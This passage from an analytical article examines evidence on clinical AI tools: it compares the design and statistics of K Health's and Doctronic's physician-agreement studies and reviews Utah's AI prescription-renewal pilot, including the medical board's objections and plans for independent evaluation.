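Adults with acute symptoms made 1,023 visits to the clinic between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers kept the 733 visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate for these. They then excluded 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI had withheld its recommendations and 45 handled by someone other than a physician. That left 461 visits, or 45 percent of the total.

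The AI and the physician agreed in 262 of the 461 visits, or 56.8 percent. The selection of visits probably helped the AI, since it excluded unfamiliar symptoms and cases where the software had low confidence. If the 133 visits without recommendations had counted as disagreements, the rate would have been about 44 percent.

Four experienced physicians then graded both sets of recommendations for all 199 visits where the two disagreed and a random sample of 85 of the 262 visits where they agreed. To make the results represent the whole group, each sampled agreement counted as 262 ÷ 85, or 3.08 visits, and each disagreement counted once. Without these weights, disagreements would have made up 70 percent of the results instead of 43 percent.

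| Grade | AI | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1 percent | 67.1 percent |
| Reasonable | 9.1 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Inadequate | 11.1 percent | 16.1 percent |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8 percent | 4.6 percent |

The graders rated the AI higher in 20.8 percent of visits and the physician higher in 11.3 percent. They rated both inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5 percent.

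The AI's lead came mostly from visits for urinary symptoms. Graders preferred the AI in about 43 more visits than they preferred the physician, and urinary symptoms accounted for about 28 of that difference. Graders often criticized physicians for treating recurrent urinary infections without ordering a urine test or culture. For respiratory symptoms, the most common type of complaint, graders preferred the AI in 15.9 percent of visits and the physician in 11.7 percent.

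The definition of "optimal" may also have favoured the AI, because it required care to follow guidelines and K Health had built guideline rules into the software. But the graders read the transcript of the video visit, so they could mark the AI down for missing facts that the patient mentioned only to the physician.

The graders could tell which recommendations came from the AI because the formats differed. They also often disagreed with each other. A third grader joined when the first two graders' scores for either the AI or the physician were more than one level apart on the four-level scale. This happened in 116 of the 284 graded visits, including 114 of the 199 in which the AI and the physician disagreed.

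The reported kappa of 0.756 therefore looks surprisingly high. Zeltzer and colleagues probably calculated it from the final scores, which the graders recorded after discussing those 116 visits. The graders' agreement before discussion was likely lower, and another team would need that figure to judge how consistent the grading was.

### How open the K Health study is

| Item | Access | What an outsider could do with it |
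|---|---|---|
| Statistical code | Posted with the article | Check the weights and confidence intervals |
| Grading instructions | In the supplement | Grade visits by the same rules |
| Protocol | On request | Compare the plan with the published analysis |
| De-identified data | On request, with approval from Cedars-Sinai's ethics board | Recompute the results and possibly regrade the visits |
| AI system | Proprietary, with a general description in the supplement | Nothing without K Health's help |

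This is more than Doctronic has released. The paper also gives the number of visits excluded for each reason, which the Doctronic preprint doesn't. But researchers who promise to share data on request often don't, so outsiders can rely only on the code and instructions until someone obtains the records.

A re-run could be easier than with a language model, because software of this kind normally gives the same output for the same input. But K Health would need to have kept the version from June 2024 and the medical records as they stood before each visit.

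The study also isn't independent of K Health, which paid for it and whose employees extracted data, worked on the analysis and took part in the grading. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic. The most useful check would be to put both sets of recommendations into the same format and have outside physicians regrade a sample of visits.

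### Why 56.8 percent and 99.2 percent can't be compared

It's tempting to put K Health's 56.8 percent beside Doctronic's 99.2 percent and conclude that Doctronic has the better system. But the two studies counted different things. In the K Health study, the AI and the physician had to match on all of these:

- the group of diagnoses, such as viral respiratory illness
- the prescription, including the class, type and dose of the drug
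- the types of laboratory test
- any non-urgent referral
- any urgent referral

A single mismatch made the whole visit count as a disagreement. Doctronic's 99.2 percent figure covers only the treatment plan, and its LLM judge could count two plans as agreeing even if one included an extra test.

Requiring a match on all five items lowers the agreement rate quickly. If the AI and the physician matched on each item in 89 percent of visits, and mismatches on different items were independent, they would match on all five in only 56 percent (0.89⁵). The true rates for single items could be quite different. Their average can't be above about 91 percent, because each of the 199 disagreements involved a mismatch on at least one item, but it could be much lower if those visits had several mismatches each.

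Under K Health's rule, at least three of the four pairs of notes that Doctronic printed would count as disagreements. In the strep case, the diagnoses differed and only the clinician had decided to treat strep, yet Doctronic's judge accepted the plans. The AI added blood tests in the reflux case and urine tests in the flank-pain case. The four pairs aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate Doctronic's overall rate under this rule.

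K Health's stricter rule isn't always better, because it counts harmless differences as disagreements. K Health's graders gave the AI and the physician the same rating in the equivalent of 313 visits, although the two had agreed in only 262. At least 51 of the 199 disagreements were therefore between recommendations that the graders considered equally good or equally bad. Doctronic's looser rule, however, can hide differences that matter to the patient.

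The physicians' exposure to the AI also differed. Doctronic's clinicians received the AI's note before the visit, while K Health's physicians may never have scrolled down to the recommendations. This difference could have produced more agreement in the Doctronic study even if the systems and patients had been identical.

The 56.8 percent figure is therefore not evidence against Doctronic. A fair comparison would require grading both sets of visits by the same rule.

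Both studies found that when the AI and the clinician differed, reviewers preferred the AI more often, by 35 visits to 9 in Doctronic's review and by the equivalent of 96 to 52 in K Health's. This somewhat supports the idea that a clinician's answer isn't always better. But the reviewers in both studies could recognise the AI's work, so a shared bias could explain part of the similarity.

The Boston study of Google's AMIE comes closer to what a replication would need. But its 55 matches in 98 cases can't be compared with Doctronic's 81 percent either, because AMIE was scored against the final diagnosis in the chart, while Doctronic was scored against what a clinician wrote after reading the AI's note. The study also tested a different system, and Doctronic's could be better or worse.

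### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

The Utah data do concern Doctronic. On 6 January 2026 the state announced what it called the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system take part in prescription renewals (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Patients can ask the AI to renew any of about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

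In its report on the launch, Deseret News (2026) listed among its key points Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That figure almost certainly comes from the 2025 study, which covered urgent care visits, whereas the pilot concerns long-term drugs that another clinician has already chosen. It is unclear from the news report whether state officials relied on the figure when they approved the pilot.

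Renewing a prescription is a different task from making a first diagnosis. To renew a blood pressure drug, the AI needs to find out whether the patient's kidneys still tolerate it, not why her blood pressure is high. A system could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly, with review afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The second phase could originally begin after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve each move to the second phase.

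### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9 percent. They agreed with 69 percent of the referrals and considered the other 31 percent too cautious.

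For every 1,000 cases, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 193 | 87 considered this too cautious |

The AI and the first reviewer therefore agreed in about 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85 percent. If "too cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the drug, a program that always recommended renewal would have agreed with the physicians in 742 cases. Kappa is about 0.61. The AI did better than automatic approval, but the 91 percent figure overstates how well it distinguished suitable requests from unsuitable ones.

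A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

The second review left out the approved renewals, so it could only raise the figure, as happens when a panel reviews only the disagreements in a diagnostic study. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 6 of every 91, the losses would have cancelled out the gains and the figure would have stayed at 91 percent.

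Even 97 percent leaves a meaningful number of doubtful renewals when nobody checks them in advance. If the AI recommended 10,000 renewals at these rates, the first physician would have wanted more information in 900 cases, and the second physician would have agreed in 300 of those. Some of these patients would have been fine without further checks, but the percentages don't show how many.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which creates a conflict of interest because the state normally requires an AI tool to reach a set rate of agreement with its reviewers before it can operate with less supervision. The reviewers also saw the AI's recommendations, so anchoring could have raised agreement here too. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, which made it hard for them to notice questions the AI should have asked.

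Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the percentages, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95 percent interval around 91 percent would run from about 84 to 95 percent if the AI had recommended 100 renewals, and from about 89 to 93 percent if it had recommended 1,000.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post that credits the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72 percent of cases in which the AI recommended renewal during the first five months. The two figures probably have different denominators. For example, many patients may have given up or failed an identity check before the AI reached a decision. Until Doctronic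 or the state publishes a count for each step, multiplying the 2,317 requests by 72 or 91 percent would not give a reliable result.

The same post reports that Doctronic publicly claims 97 percent agreement with human doctors, which matches the figure after the second review. Anyone who quotes it should add that the first physician agreed with 91 percent and that neither figure includes the cases the AI passed on.

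The pilot shows that Doctronic's physicians usually accept the renewals its AI recommends. It provides no support for the 2025 study's 81 percent agreement on diagnoses, and little for its 99.2 percent agreement on treatment plans, because the AI in Utah doesn't choose treatments.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, including a check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that assessment, it said, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

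The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also said the AI has to ask about side effects, allergies, interactions and whether the drug still works. They invited the board to examine how often the AI agreed with physicians as the data came in.

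Those rates can't fully answer the board's objection. Suppose a patient's kidney function has worsened since her last prescription, but neither she nor the AI mentions it. The AI recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong in the information provided, and the case counts as agreement.

The AI relies on a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, which doesn't include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or a doctor's note that the patient should stop taking a drug. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It also wrote that the safety and effectiveness of such renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the patients who choose the service differ from others.

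The office still decided not to require access to the full medical record. It argued that many pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without it, and that a requirement would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patients decline.

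One part of the memo's argument is weaker than it looks, because the drug list apparently still included drugs for which a missing laboratory result could matter. The office says the list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memo proposes that patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone or certain blood thinners have recent laboratory results on file. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital.

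The dispute later became less confrontational. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record that the board heard from outside experts and discussed forming a working group with the AI office. The group now meets regularly. A week after that meeting, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, wrote to the board with its own concerns and asked it to press for strong safeguards.

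### Independent checks on the pilot

Utah has some evidence that doesn't come from Doctronic's physicians. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had also tried to make the system fail and found possible weaknesses, although the office judged that the safeguards would protect typical users. The absence of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but if a patient's kidney disease worsens over a year, she and her doctor may not connect it with a prescription renewal.

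The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists a third-party evaluation of the pilot data as "initiated", along with plans for outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports. The slides include no findings from either. They state that reviewing clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other, but give no numbers or method. If that comparison used only cases in which the first physician had disagreed with the AI, it would make clinicians look less consistent than they are.

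In October Utah announced more pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The AI office's FAQ describes a role for third-party evaluators in vetting new proposals. Such vetting could improve future pilots, but it would not check the 91 percent figure that Doctronic's physicians reported.

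An independent reviewer could learn most by drawing a random sample of all requests, including the approved ones, and giving outside physicians the patients' full medical records. These physicians would decide on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer could then estimate how often the AI had incomplete information, which Doctronic's own reviews can't measure.

The reviewer would also need to know which version of the system handled each request. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs where it has been too cautious. Such a change could reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 cases, but it could also increase the 65 renewals that a physician questioned. After the change, results from the first five months would no longer describe the system patients use.

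Utah may soon require hospitals to record which version of each clinical AI tool they are running. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the state's AI office posted a draft law with this requirement on 24 November. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician's evaluation of a specific output before it reaches the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count. By that definition, only the pilot's first phase guarantees meaningful review of every renewal.
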